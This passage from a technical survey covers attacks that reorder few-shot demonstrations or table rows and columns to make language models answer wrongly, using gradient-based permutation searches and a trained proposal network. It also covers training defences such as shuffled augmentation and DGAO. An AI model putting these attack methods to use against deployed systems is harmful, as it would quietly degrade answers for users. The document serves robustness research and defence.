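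But a very low temperature makes the search harder. Mena and colleagues warn that gradients vanish when the temperature is too low and that the blends become meaningless when it is too high. In the example, raising A's score in slot 1 by a small amount moves the diagonal entries by 0.098 times that amount at temperature 1, but by only 0.0002 times that amount at 0.1. The repeated divisions also converge more slowly. At temperature 0.1, the entry for A in slot 1 has reached only 0.994 after 80 rounds, because the share of A left in slot 2 shrinks slowly, to 1/3, 1/5, 1/7 and so on.

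The same scores always give the same matrix, so a search that needs variety adds Gumbel noise to every entry before applying the operator. The noise doesn't depend on the scores, so the software can still compute how changing each score would alter the result. Unlike the sorting method for the Plackett-Luce distribution, this method is only approximate. In the two-demonstration example, about 79% of noisy draws favour A B, whereas drawing each ordering in proportion to the exponential of its total would give 88%. Matching those proportions exactly would require a separate noise value for each of the n! orderings.

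Finally, the attacker uses the Hungarian algorithm to get a real ordering. It finds the permutation matrix with the highest total score without going through all n! of them. For the limit in the table, it picks A B, whose entries add up to 1.46, over B A, which totals 0.54. The main risk of this approach is that the model may react differently to this ordering than it did to the blend.

### A network that proposes bad orders

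Chen and colleagues use these parts in their permutation-proposal network (P-Net), which learns from many questions what kind of order does harm. An earlier workshop version of the attack already included this network. The P-Net is built on the encoder of FLAN-large, a fairly small language model. With LoRA, it has a twentieth as many trainable parameters as the Llama model it attacks.

The encoder reads the demonstrations, the new question and the right answer, and produces one vector h_i for each demonstration. The vectors form the rows of a matrix H, from which the P-Net computes a relationship matrix

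$$R = g(HWH^{\top})$$

Each pair of demonstrations gets a single number, R_ij = g(h_i^⊤ W h_j), where W is a matrix of learned weights and g is a nonlinear function applied to each entry. The question and answer also get a vector, which isn't used directly in R, but their content can influence the demonstrations' vectors through the encoder's attention. The P-Net then adds Gumbel noise to R and applies the Sinkhorn operator, with 80 rounds and a temperature of 0.1, to get a matrix close to a permutation matrix.

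To train the P-Net, the software reorders the demonstrations' embeddings with this matrix, passes them to the victim model and measures the model's loss on the correct answer. It then backpropagates the gradient through the victim model and the matrix to the P-Net, and updates the P-Net's weights to increase that loss. Once trained, the P-Net can produce an order for a new question without running the victim model.

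Chen and colleagues interpret R_ij as the increase in difficulty from swapping demonstrations i and j. The Sinkhorn step instead uses it as a score for moving demonstration j into slot i. The two interpretations are equivalent for two demonstrations, but with three, the first can move to the end while the others move up one slot, so that no pair has simply swapped places. Training rewards only the victim's final loss, so the entries need not measure the effect of swaps.

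The P-Net could also raise the victim's loss by blending several demonstrations into gibberish, which may raise it more than any real ordering would. Chen and colleagues therefore penalize blends by subtracting a multiple of the matrix's entropy from the P-Net's objective. They tried four weights for this penalty while training the P-Net and the victim together. At 0.3, the lowest, the P-Net's gradients stayed small, and the researchers suspected that the P-Net was raising the loss by making demonstrations overlap. The gradients were largest at 1.0, the value they chose, and smaller at 3.0 and 10.0.

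When used to attack the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, the P-Net came close to the success rate of exhaustive search (over 50% on one task and over 80% on the other) with different numbers of demonstrations. This is arguably stronger evidence that order matters than the exhaustive search result, some of which may reflect chance failures. The P-Net proposes an order before the victim model answers, so it can't select for chance failures. Since its success rate is nearly as high, most of the damage must come from orders that are predictably bad.

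Two omissions weaken this conclusion. Chen and colleagues don't describe the items they used to train the attacking P-Net, so it isn't clear how far the network had to generalize. They also compare its success rate only with that of exhaustive search, not with that of random orders. If a large share of orders are bad for a typical item, random orders would often succeed too. With two demonstrations, for example, a random order is the worse of the two half the time.

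### Searching by gradient for each table

*The Power of Order* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same relaxation without training a network to propose orders. Its attack, Adversarial Table Permutation, rearranges the rows and columns of a table that a model has to answer a question about. The success rates on tables can't be carried over to few-shot prompts, but the method would need little change to reorder demonstrations. The study also compares the attack with several simpler searches, which the tests of the P-Net did not.

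The header row stays on top, but the data rows and the columns can change order. A table with eight data rows and eight columns has 8! × 8!, or about 1.6 billion, arrangements. Dong and colleagues removed the roughly 1% of questions whose answers depend on the layout, such as those about the first row.

For each question, the attack keeps one matrix of scores for the rows and one for the columns. At each step, it turns both into doubly stochastic matrices, uses them to blend the table's embeddings, and measures the model's loss on the right answer. It then changes the scores to raise that loss. After 20 steps, the Hungarian algorithm converts the two matrices into an actual ordering of the rows and columns. The full attack takes about 10 seconds per question on one A100 GPU. A five-step version takes about 3 seconds and does less damage.

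The model also needs a position number for each token and a mask that controls which tokens attention can use. These can't be blended, because no token position is partly the 12th and partly the 40th. The attack therefore also runs the Hungarian algorithm at every step and uses the resulting permutations for positions and masks, while the embeddings stay blended. A jump from one permutation to another has no gradient, so the gradient that guides the search comes only through the embeddings.

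Dong and colleagues found that matrices came close enough to real permutations only at temperatures of about 0.05 or lower, where the calculation became unstable in the 16-bit number formats that language models often use. One of these formats, float16, can't store numbers above 65,504. Dividing a score above about 0.55 by a temperature of 0.05 and taking the exponential gives a number beyond that limit. The other common format, bfloat16, allows much larger numbers but stores only two or three significant digits, so it rounds 0.99995 to 1. Working with logarithms can prevent the overflow but not the rounding.

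The attack subtracts the entropy of both matrices from its objective instead of lowering the temperature. On FeTaQA, a set of table questions with full-sentence answers, this lowered the score under attack from 0.18 to 0.14 for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and from 0.33 to 0.31 for Llama 3.1. Doubling the penalty weakened the attack on both models, probably because the search then focused more on sharpening the matrices than on raising the loss.

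The P-Net also penalizes entropy but keeps a temperature of 0.1, and Chen and colleagues found that changing the temperature had little effect. At temperatures from 0.03 to 0.3, the model they trained against the P-Net scored between 55.4 and 55.8 on average across orders and between 39.6 and 40.6 on the worst order. So a low temperature doesn't necessarily ruin the procedure, although these scores measure the trained model and not the strength of the attack.

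### How much the gradient adds

Dong and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 grade how well each answer matched the reference, from 0 to 1, without seeing the table. Its grades had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with those of human raters. ROUGE-L, the word-overlap score that Chen and colleagues used, matched the human grades much less closely. Word overlap can hide damage as well as exaggerate it. In one case, a model under attack listed many cells of the table without ever reaching an answer, but the recall version of ROUGE-L still gave it a perfect score because the list contained the right words.

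The table below gives scores on FeTaQA for five of the ten models in the study. Lower scores mean a stronger attack. The evolutionary search repeatedly modifies the most damaging arrangements found so far, with a budget of 30 runs.

| Model | Original table | One random arrangement | Worst of 20 random | Evolutionary search | Gradient attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
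| Qwen2.5 14B Instruct | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| CodeLlama 7B Instruct | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.13 |

Nearly half of the drop for Llama 3.1 comes from shuffling the table at random. A table's original layout is rarely arbitrary. Its rows may run by date, and its first column often names each row's subject, so shuffling removes something that helps a reader. Demonstrations usually have no such natural order, so a random arrangement is a fairer baseline for comparison with ordering attacks. From that baseline, the worst of 20 random arrangements lowers Llama 3.1's score by 0.04, and the gradient attack lowers it by 0.10.

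Part of that advantage comes from extra computation. Each gradient step adds a backward pass to an ordinary run of the model. The backward pass takes at least as much computation as the run, so 20 steps take at least as much as 40 runs. But if scores follow a normal curve, going from 20 random arrangements to 40 would increase the drop by only about 16%, so the gradient seems to find arrangements that random sampling would be unlikely to find. The evolutionary search was hardly better than random sampling.

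The exact size of these drops is uncertain. For eight of the models, Dong and colleagues also give separate results for FeTaQA's training and evaluation questions. The figures above for original tables and single random arrangements match the training results, while those for the gradient attack match the evaluation results. For Llama 3.1 Instruct, the evaluation figures would be 0.48 for the original table and 0.37 for a random arrangement. The gradient attack still produces a lower score than the worst of 20 on both sets of questions for all eight models.

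Rearranging only rows or only columns did much less harm. Llama 3.1 Instruct scored 0.42 when the attack could move only rows and 0.40 when it could move only columns. Reversing the rows or the columns was a weak attack on most models.

At least for tables, the attack works nearly as well without the right answer. In this version, it looks for an arrangement that moves the model's output as far as possible from its output for the original table. On WikiTQ (WTQ), a set of questions about Wikipedia tables, this lowered Llama 3.1 Instruct's score from 0.46 to 0.26, compared with 0.22 when the attack used the right answer. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5's score fell from 0.47 to 0.28 without the right answer and to 0.26 with it.

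### Closed models and transfer

Gradient attacks can't be run directly on models whose weights are secret, so Dong and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4o, both since superseded, only with random arrangements, reversals and the evolutionary search. On WikiTQ, GPT-4o fell from 0.95 to 0.78 under a random arrangement and to 0.65 under the worst of 20. Gemini 2.5 fell from 0.88 to 0.68 and 0.61 respectively. On FeTaQA, testing a single random arrangement would have missed most of GPT-4o's weakness, because one arrangement lowered its score only from 0.94 to 0.90, while the worst of 20 lowered it to 0.77.

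An attacker could also run a gradient attack on an open model and use the resulting order against a closed one. *The Power of Order* claims in its introduction that damaging layouts transfer between model families, but it doesn't measure transfer and leaves attacks through a substitute model to future work. For demonstrations, Lu and colleagues found that rankings of orders correlate only weakly between models, which is evidence against transfer. That correlation covers whole rankings, so a few orders could still be bad for many models, but an attacker would have to check this on the target.

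### What each search requires

| Search | Access to the victim | Runs of the victim | Right answer needed? | Tested as an attack on demonstrations? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All orderings | Outputs | n! per item | Yes, to identify the worst | Yes |
| Random orderings | Outputs | As many as the attacker chooses | Yes, to identify the worst | No, on tables |
| Reversed Plackett-Luce | Outputs | 235 orderings, each on many labelled examples, once per task | Only for the labelled examples | No |
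| P-Net | Gradients, during training | None to propose an order once trained | Yes, as an input | Yes |
| Adversarial Table Permutation | Gradients, for every item | 20 forward and backward passes per item | No, but it helps | No, on tables |

Sophisticated search methods are unnecessary when the prompt has only a few demonstrations. Testing all 24 orderings of four demonstrations takes less compute than 20 gradient steps. With five demonstrations there are 120 orderings, and a gradient search starts to save work. Against a closed model, random sampling is the obvious choice for a single question, but the Plackett-Luce search might do better at finding one order for a whole task.

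Setting up the P-Net takes a lot of computation, because it has to be trained on the victim's gradients, but using it afterwards takes very little. It therefore offers little to an attacker with one question, and is much more useful to a developer who wants to train a model on damaging orders and needs a new one for every training example.

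## Training on many orders: shuffling, augmentation and reinforcement learning

A developer can make a model less sensitive to order without searching for bad orders. The simplest defence is to train it on each item with the demonstrations in several random orders, always with the same right answer. A cue that helps in only one order then no longer reliably predicts the answer.

### The average loss over orders

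With D for a set of demonstrations and π(D) for one ordering of it, this kind of training minimizes

$$L_{avg}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(D,x,y)}\left[\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}-\log P_\theta(y\mid\pi(D),x)\right]$$

The outer average is over training items, and the inner one is over the orderings of each item's demonstrations. Ordinary training has only the outer average. In practice, the software samples a few orderings instead of computing the full inner average. It can reshuffle the demonstrations each time it reaches an item, which adds no training steps, or store several shuffled copies of every item, which makes the training set several times larger. Adding altered copies like this is called data augmentation.

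Averaging the loss over orders can hide a bad order, but less than we might expect, because the loss rises steeply as the probability of the right answer falls. If the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 in 23 of 24 orders and 0.1 in the last, the average loss is 0.20, and the one bad order accounts for nearly half of it. For the same reason, the average loss favours even performance across orders. It is 1.20 for two orders with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, but 0.69 if both probabilities are 0.5.

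Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Order Fairness*, object that this objective treats every order as a separate example and never explicitly penalizes differences between orders. Its logarithm does penalize some differences implicitly, but not those where two orders give the right answer the same probability and favour different wrong answers. A bigger limitation is that the objective covers only the training items, so a model can memorize their answers in every order and still be sensitive to order on new questions.

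### In-context tuning

In *Meta-learning via Language Model In-context Tuning*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2021), a different group from PEARL's, ran an early test of training on varied prompts. They fine-tuned small models on few-shot prompts from many tasks, then tested them on other tasks. For each training question, they randomly drew an instruction and a set of demonstrations, so the prompts varied in both the examples and their order.

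They used two collections of tasks: LAMA, which tests factual knowledge, and BinaryClfs, a set of 204 yes-or-no classification tasks. The models had between 110 million and 900 million parameters and saw at most five demonstrations. To measure the effect of order, they held the instruction and the set of demonstrations fixed, computed the variance of accuracy across orderings, and averaged the result over instructions and sets. In-context tuning lowered this variance by 68% on LAMA and 83% on BinaryClfs. An 83% drop in variance is a drop of about 59% in standard deviation. The variance from choosing different demonstrations fell less, by 56% on LAMA and 40% on BinaryClfs.

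Chen, Zhong and colleagues conjectured that the models became less sensitive because they had seen many orders and selections during training. Their experiment can't confirm this, because it only compares tuned models with untuned ones. Separating the effect of shuffling from that of learning the format would require a third group, tuned on the same prompts in a fixed order. Learning the format could matter a lot, since the untuned models could barely do the classification tasks. With five demonstrations, the 345-million-parameter GPT-2 scored 57.8 on a scale where guessing gives 50, and tuning raised this to 67.4.

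### Shuffled copies and lower accuracy

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Position-Aware Parameter Efficient Fine-Tuning Approach for Reducing Positional Bias in LLMs*, shuffled lists of 20 candidates. The model had to pick the product that a customer would buy next, or the paper that another paper cites. They trained two 13-billion-parameter models on three or five shuffled copies of each list, changing only a small number of added weights. With LoRA, the average accuracy of one of these models, Longchat, rose from 25% to 83% on the product task. The standard deviation of its accuracy across positions of the right candidate fell from about 7 points to 2. Here too, the baseline model had no training on the task.

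Chu and colleagues compared training on shuffled copies with ordinary fine-tuning and got a much less favourable result. Using 2,000 training items per task, they trained one model on each item in a single order and another on each item in eight random orders. They call the second method position-aware fine-tuning (PAFT), though unlike the original it changes all of the model's weights. They tested both models on new questions in eight random orders.

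On GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, each prompt had four demonstrations. The 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 reached 14.43% accuracy when trained on eight orders of each item, compared with 22.81% after ordinary fine-tuning. Its consistency rate, a measure of how often the answers to a question agree across orders, rose from 56.85% to 58.99%. On SearchQA, where the prompt contains five retrieved documents instead of demonstrations, accuracy fell from 58.76% to 56.31% and the consistency rate rose from 81.21% to 86.48%. *Towards Order Fairness* gives slightly different figures for these runs in its main results, which cover three models and five tasks. There, training on the shuffled copies lowered accuracy in 14 of the 15 model-task pairs and raised the consistency rate in 12.

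### Agreement on a wrong answer

Higher consistency doesn't help if the model has settled on a wrong answer, so Chu and colleagues report two measures. For M questions in N orders each, let c_j(a) be the number of orders in which the model gives answer a to question j, and let y_j be the right answer. The consistency rate (CR) and overconfidence rate (OR) are

$$CR=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\max_{a}\frac{c_j(a)}{N}\qquad\qquad OR=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\max_{a\neq y_j}\frac{c_j(a)}{N}$$

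The consistency rate counts the most common answer to each question, right or wrong, while the overconfidence rate counts the most common wrong answer. Despite its name, the overconfidence rate does not measure the probability that the model assigns to its answers.

Suppose the right answer to a question is 12, and a model answers 12 under three of eight orders, 15 under four and 20 under one. Its accuracy is 37.5%, and its consistency and overconfidence rates are both 50%. If further training makes it answer 15 every time, accuracy falls to zero and the other two rates rise to 100%. Something like this happened to Llama 3.2 on GSM8K, where the shuffled copies raised the overconfidence rate from 37.56% to 46.87%. The overconfidence rate rose in all 15 cases.

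Chu and colleagues conclude that models trained on augmented data lose accuracy as they gain agreement. But their comparison changes the amount of training as well as the variety of orders. Both models made three passes through their data in batches of eight, which gives 750 steps for ordinary fine-tuning and 6,000 for the shuffled copies. The second model therefore trained on each answer 24 times instead of three, which makes memorization more likely. A fair control would train for 6,000 steps on eight unshuffled copies of each item. If that model lost as much accuracy, the loss could not be attributed to shuffling.

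*Order Doesn't Matter, But Reasoning Does* (2025) makes a similar comparison for logical reasoning, shuffling premises instead of demonstrations. After equal numbers of training steps, models trained on shuffled premises were more accurate than models trained on the original order, and the gap grew as training went on. The paper also sorted the shuffled orders by how far they departed from the original. Accuracy varied by more than ten points depending on the degree of shuffling used in training, and fully random shuffling did best overall.

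Fine-tuning can also lower accuracy without any shuffling. In *Stable-RAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 answered questions from five retrieved documents, and ordinary fine-tuning lowered its average score from 45.7% to 42.1%. The paper's own method raised the score to over 52%, even though it builds its training data by running the model on all 120 orders of the documents. It groups the orders that lead to similar internal states and has the model write out one answer per group. For each question that the model gets right in some orders and wrong in others, it trains the model to prefer its most common right answer to its most common wrong one. It skips questions that the model already gets right in every order. So training on many orders doesn't have to reduce accuracy, and repetition probably caused much of the loss that Chu and colleagues saw.

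Shuffled training has also been tested against deliberately harmful orders, as a baseline for PEARL, and a later section covers those results.

### Rewarding right answers across a group of orders

Chu and colleagues propose reinforcement learning as an alternative to supervised training on shuffled copies. Supervised training makes the dataset's answer more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and software gives each one a reward. The answer's advantage, which is its reward minus a baseline, determines whether training makes that answer more or less likely, and how strongly.

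A common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline. Dual Group Advantage Optimization (DGAO), which Chu and colleagues introduced in May 2026, instead groups answers to N orders of the same question, with one answer per order. Each answer gets a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.

Let r_ji be the reward for question j in order i, r̄_j the average reward for that question, and b the average over all M questions in the batch. DGAO computes two advantages and combines them with a weight α between 0 and 1:

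$$A_{group}(j)=\bar r_j-b\qquad\qquad A_{ind}(j,i)=r_{ji}-\bar r_j$$

$$A(j,i)=\alpha\,A_{group}(j)+(1-\alpha)\,A_{ind}(j,i)$$

The between-group advantage, A_group, is the same for all answers to a question and is positive if the model did better on that question than on the batch as a whole. The within-group advantage, A_ind, compares an answer with the model's answers to the same question in other orders. Chu and colleagues intend A_group to reward stability and A_ind to reward accuracy. Finally, the software subtracts the batch mean from the combined advantages and divides the result by their standard deviation.

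For example, a batch might contain two questions, each in four orders. The model answers question 1 correctly in three orders and question 2 in one. The average rewards are 0.75 and 0.25, and the batch average is 0.5, so the between-group advantages are +0.25 and −0.25. On question 1, the within-group advantage is +0.25 for a right answer and −0.75 for the wrong one. On question 2, it is +0.75 for the right answer and −0.25 for a wrong one. The table gives the final advantages, after division by the standard deviation.

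| α | Question 1, right (3 answers) | Question 1, wrong (1 answer) | Question 2, right (1 answer) | Question 2, wrong (3 answers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.58 | −1.73 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 0.8 | +1.15 | +0.23 | −0.23 | −1.15 |
| 1 | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

At α = 0, the rarer outcome on each question gets the advantage with the larger magnitude. At α = 0.8, the wrong answer to question 1 has a positive advantage and the right answer to question 2 has a negative one, because the question's average reward counts for more than the answer's own reward. Chu and colleagues use α = 0.5, which gives every right answer the same positive advantage and every wrong answer the same negative one.

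The model then changes its weights to increase

$$\frac{1}{MN}\sum_{j,i}\min\left(\rho_{ji}\hat A_{ji},\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_{ji},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_{ji}\right)-\beta D_{KL}$$

where Â is the final advantage and ρ is the probability of the answer under the new weights divided by its probability under the weights that produced it. Clipping replaces ρ with the nearest value between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, a right answer that had a probability of 0.30 earns no further credit once its probability passes 0.36. A wrong answer with the same starting probability adds no further pressure once it falls below 0.24. The term D_KL measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy, and β, here 0.05, sets the penalty for moving.

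### What DGAO achieved

DGAO starts with supervised training on half of the 16,000 shuffled examples and uses the other half for reinforcement learning. Chu and colleagues tested it on models of 3 to 4 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. It gave higher accuracy than ordinary fine-tuning in all 15 cases and a higher consistency rate in 14. The gains depend heavily on what the test reorders. The table shows the average change in percentage points relative to ordinary fine-tuning, calculated from their main results. The tasks with demonstrations are SST-2, GSM8K and CM17K, another set of mathematics problems. The tasks with documents are SQuAD v2 and SearchQA.

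| What the test reorders | Training | Accuracy | Consistency rate | Overconfidence rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Shuffled copies (PAFT) | −4.55 | +3.44 | +6.33 |
| Demonstrations | DGAO | +0.44 | +0.46 | −1.86 |
| Documents | Shuffled copies (PAFT) | −5.25 | +1.65 | +6.60 |
| Documents | DGAO | +2.44 | +1.59 | −1.02 |

For few-shot prompts, DGAO avoids the loss of accuracy but barely changes sensitivity to order. The consistency rates come from eight random orders per question, while a four-shot prompt has 24 possible orders and the 16-shot prompts used for SST-2 have about 21 trillion. The results are therefore weak evidence about an attacker who searches for the worst order.

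Some of the reported numbers can't all be right. For a single question, the most common answer is either the right one or the most common wrong one, so the consistency rate can't exceed the sum of accuracy and the overconfidence rate. Five of the 45 main results break this rule. For Llama 3.2 on CM17K after DGAO, accuracy (15.19%) and the overconfidence rate (51.14%) add up to 66.33%, but the consistency rate is 70.61%. Four of the five are the DGAO results with the largest reported reductions in overconfidence. This could have happened if the software counted empty or unreadable answers in one measure but not in another. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, readers shouldn't rely much on the reported reductions in overconfidence on mathematics.

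Chu and colleagues also compared DGAO with GRPO on Llama 3.2. On SQuAD v2, GRPO had an accuracy of 73.11% and a consistency rate of 88.15%, both slightly below ordinary fine-tuning, while DGAO reached 75.44% and 89.60%. On GSM8K, accuracy was similar (22.92% for GRPO and 23.19% for DGAO), but consistency was 55.70% for GRPO and 58.47% for DGAO. It is unclear whether GRPO, like DGAO, began with supervised training on shuffled examples. If it didn't, that training could explain part of the difference. The between-group advantage explains little of the difference on SQuAD v2, because DGAO without it (α = 0) reached 75.41% accuracy and 89.16% consistency.

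The evidence for transfer to other tasks is hard to interpret. Chu and colleagues trained models with DGAO on SQuAD v2 or CM17K and tested them on SST-2, SearchQA and GSM8K. They divide the consistency rate by accuracy because, they argue, comparing consistency directly would be unfair to a model that has not trained on the test task. This ratio goes up when accuracy goes down. On GSM8K, it is 2.5 for ordinary fine-tuning and 4.0 for training on shuffled copies, which Chu and colleagues criticize for its wrong answers. A higher ratio on a new task could therefore mean only that the model is less accurate there.

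Longer prompts give a clearer test. With 32 documents instead of five, Llama 3.2's accuracy on SQuAD v2 was 60.61% after ordinary fine-tuning, 37.48% after PAFT and 63.89% after DGAO, so DGAO kept its advantage. But on SST-2, when a model trained with 16 demonstrations was given 32, accuracy fell from 88–91% to 55–58% across the three methods, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

Training with DGAO takes about four times as much GPU time as ordinary fine-tuning. On SearchQA, training the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model took 0.85 GPU hours with DGAO, 0.81 with GRPO and 0.22 with ordinary fine-tuning. The choice of training method does not change the compute needed to answer a question.

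### Whether DGAO rewards stability

The following analysis is this reference's own. Writing out the combined advantage gives

$$A(j,i)=(1-\alpha)\,r_{ji}+(2\alpha-1)\,\bar r_j-\alpha b$$

At α = 0.5, the setting that Chu and colleagues use, the middle term disappears and the advantage is (r_ji − b)/2, half the difference between the reward and the batch average. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the factor of one half. Computing the advantages then doesn't require knowing which answers belong to which question. So at this setting, DGAO is ordinary reinforcement learning on shuffled prompts, with the batch average as the baseline.

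At other settings the grouping affects individual updates, but on average it doesn't change their direction. Consider the update before clipping, normalization and the penalty for leaving the reference copy. Adding a constant to an answer's advantage has no effect on the expected update, because the probabilities of all possible answers must sum to one and can't all rise together. The rewards for other orders and other questions act as such constants, because the model samples each answer independently. Only the answer's own reward matters, including its share in the two averages. The expected update is therefore

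$$\left(1-\alpha+\frac{2\alpha-1}{N}-\frac{\alpha}{MN}\right)\nabla J(\theta)$$

where J is the average accuracy over questions and orders, and ∇J is the direction in which it increases fastest. With eight questions and eight orders, the factor in brackets is 0.88 at α = 0, 0.49 at 0.5 and 0.11 at 1. It is positive for every α as long as the batch has at least two questions and two orders. Changing α changes how strong the signal is relative to the noise, but the signal always points towards higher average accuracy.

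Average accuracy, J, does not measure stability. A model that gets half of the questions right in every order and the other half wrong in every order has the same J as a model that gets every question right in half of its orders, although the first is perfectly consistent and the second is as sensitive to order as possible. Reinforcement learning with this reward therefore does even less to encourage stability than supervised training on shuffled copies, where the logarithm in the loss at least favours equal probabilities of the right answer across orders.

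But α does seem to affect consistency. Chu and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 on SearchQA with eleven values of α, and the table shows five of them.

| α | Accuracy | Consistency rate | Overconfidence rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.98 | 80.30 | 25.51 |
| 0.5 | 62.51 | 84.72 | 25.43 |
| 0.8 | 59.80 | 87.50 | 26.40 |
| 0.9 | 58.50 | 84.10 | 26.90 |
| 1 | 57.82 | 80.39 | 26.19 |

We would expect the poor result at α = 1 because the signal is weak. Every answer to a question then gets the same advantage, so the model can learn which answers are right only from small differences between whole groups. Consistency rose by more than four points from α = 0 to 0.5, which is harder to explain because accuracy rose by only half a point.

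Normalization may partly explain the difference, because dividing by the batch's standard deviation gives some batches more weight than others, and that standard deviation depends on α. Noise may also contribute. When α is above 0.5, every sampled answer to a question that the model mostly gets right receives an extra upward push, which can make even wrong answers more likely. These pushes cancel out in expectation, but over a limited number of steps they might concentrate probability on answers that are already likely, which would make the model's answers agree more often. Clipping can't explain the difference if training follows the published pseudocode, which makes one update per batch, when the old and new weights are still identical and ρ is exactly 1.

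The effect could also be partly chance. Each score is an average of three runs, but it isn't clear whether these were three separately trained models or three evaluations of the same one. On SST-2, the only other task in this experiment, consistency ranged only from 98.83% to 99.30%, so any pattern would be hard to see. Several training runs at α = 0 and 0.5 on another task would show whether the difference is real.

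### Rewarding agreement directly

In March 2026, Zheng, Yuan and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reduce the effect of answer-option order (*Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*). Two months later, Chu and colleagues described DGAO as the first use of reinforcement learning against order sensitivity. Like DGAO at α = 0, the earlier method compares answers across orders of the same question. It also adds a separate reward for agreement, which does change the expected direction of training.

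They tested both changes on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. In one of the tasks, MT-Bench, the model chooses the better of two responses, and each pair is shown in both orders. The model made the same choice in both orders 25.2% of the time before training and 80.6% after standard GRPO, which treats each order as a separate prompt. Adding only the comparison of answers across orders raised this to 84.2%, adding only the agreement reward raised it to 83.1%, and adding both raised it to 88.0%. Accuracy was 75.7% after standard GRPO and 77.6% after the full method. Most of the improvement in consistency came from reinforcement learning with a reward for correctness, and the changes aimed at order added less.

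A reward for agreement can also encourage agreement on a wrong answer. In this method, a right answer scores +1 and a wrong one −1, apart from small adjustments for length and format. Agreeing with the other answers adds λ, and disagreeing subtracts λ. A right answer that disagrees therefore scores 1 − λ, while a wrong answer that agrees scores λ − 1. Both score zero at λ = 1, the value Zheng and colleagues chose, but the wrong answer scores higher at λ = 2. When they raised λ from 1 to 2, agreement on MT-Bench rose from 88.0% to 88.6% and accuracy fell from 77.6% to 76.5%. On two of the three multiple-choice tests, both accuracy and agreement fell.

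## Making demonstrations look the same in every position

Shuffled training data and rewards for agreement act on a model's answers. A developer can also target the step before the model produces an answer, by trying to give each demonstration the same internal representation in every position. If the representations didn't change with the order, and the model used each one in the same way regardless of its position when answering the new question, the order couldn't affect the answer.

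### How the causal mask ties a demonstration to its slot

*Addressing Order Sensitivity of In-Context Demonstration Examples in Causal Language Models* (Xiang, Yan and colleagues, 2024) attributes much of the problem to the causal mask. In a ten-shot prompt, the mask prevents the first demonstration from attending to any of the others, while the last can attend to all nine before it.

In a three-shot prompt, demonstration A can come first, or it can follow B, C, B then C, or C then B. The network can therefore compute five different representations of the same text. With four demonstrations the number is 16, and with ten it is 986,410.

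To see how much these representations differ, Xiang and colleagues took ten demonstrations and moved the first one back through the list without reordering the others. At each position, they recorded the final-layer representation of one of its tokens. They repeated this 100 times and averaged the similarities between positions. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, the similarity between two positions fell as low as 0.55, and the first position differed most from the rest. In Flan-T5-XL, a Google model that has no causal mask on the prompt, the similarity was usually above 0.90.

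### Two families of models

Flan-T5 has an encoder, which processes the prompt with attention in both directions, and a decoder, which writes the answer from left to right. Xiang and colleagues compared three models of this kind with four causal ones: two sizes of Llama 2 chat and two of Vicuna, a chat model built on Llama. They used MMLU and SST-5, in which the model assigns a film review one of five sentiment labels. They tested each item with ten demonstrations in 20 randomly sampled orders.

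They took a majority vote over the 20 answers to each item. Among the items where the majority answer was correct, they measured the share that the model got wrong with at least one order. On SST-5, this share was 6.7% for Flan-T5-XXL and 58.4% for the 13-billion-parameter Llama. Decoding was greedy, so random sampling doesn't explain the difference.

That share leaves out the items that the vote got wrong, which were most of the items for Flan-T5-XXL. If we multiply the vote's accuracy by the share of its right answers that held in every order, we get the percentage of all items that a model got right in all 20 orders. The MMLU figures are approximate because they combine averages over 43 subjects.

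| Model | SST-5: vote right | SST-5: of these, wrong in some order | SST-5: right in all 20 | MMLU: vote right | MMLU: of these, wrong in some order | MMLU: right in all 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-XXL (11B) | 36.4% | 6.7% | 34.0% | 53.0% | 11.1% | 47.1% |
| Flan-UL2 (20B) | 55.0% | 10.1% | 49.4% | 53.8% | 9.8% | 48.5% |
| Llama 2 chat (13B) | 48.3% | 58.4% | 20.1% | 53.2% | 19.5% | 42.8% |
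| Vicuna (13B) | 50.2% | 54.1% | 23.0% | 55.2% | 18.3% | 45.1% |

The models with two-way attention are still clearly steadier on SST-5, but on MMLU the two families are only a few points apart. The mask is the same on both tasks, so it alone can't explain why the gap is so much larger on SST-5. MMLU questions test knowledge that a model mostly has before it reads the demonstrations. On SST-5, the model has to learn the conventional boundary between "positive" and "very positive" from the demonstrations, so their order has more influence.

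The families differ in training data and position signals as well as in the mask. Google had also fine-tuned the Flan models on a large collection of language tasks. T5 models treat all distances beyond 128 tokens alike, so demonstrations far from the question appear equally distant, while Llama's position signal keeps changing with distance. Any of these differences could make a model less sensitive to order.

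### Changing the attention inside one model

A cleaner test changes which tokens can attend to which and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, applied this kind of test to the order of a prompt's parts. They gave 21 decoder-only models multiple-choice questions about a passage. Average accuracy was 69.3% when the passage came first. It fell to 54.5%, about the same as with no passage, when the passage came after the question and options.

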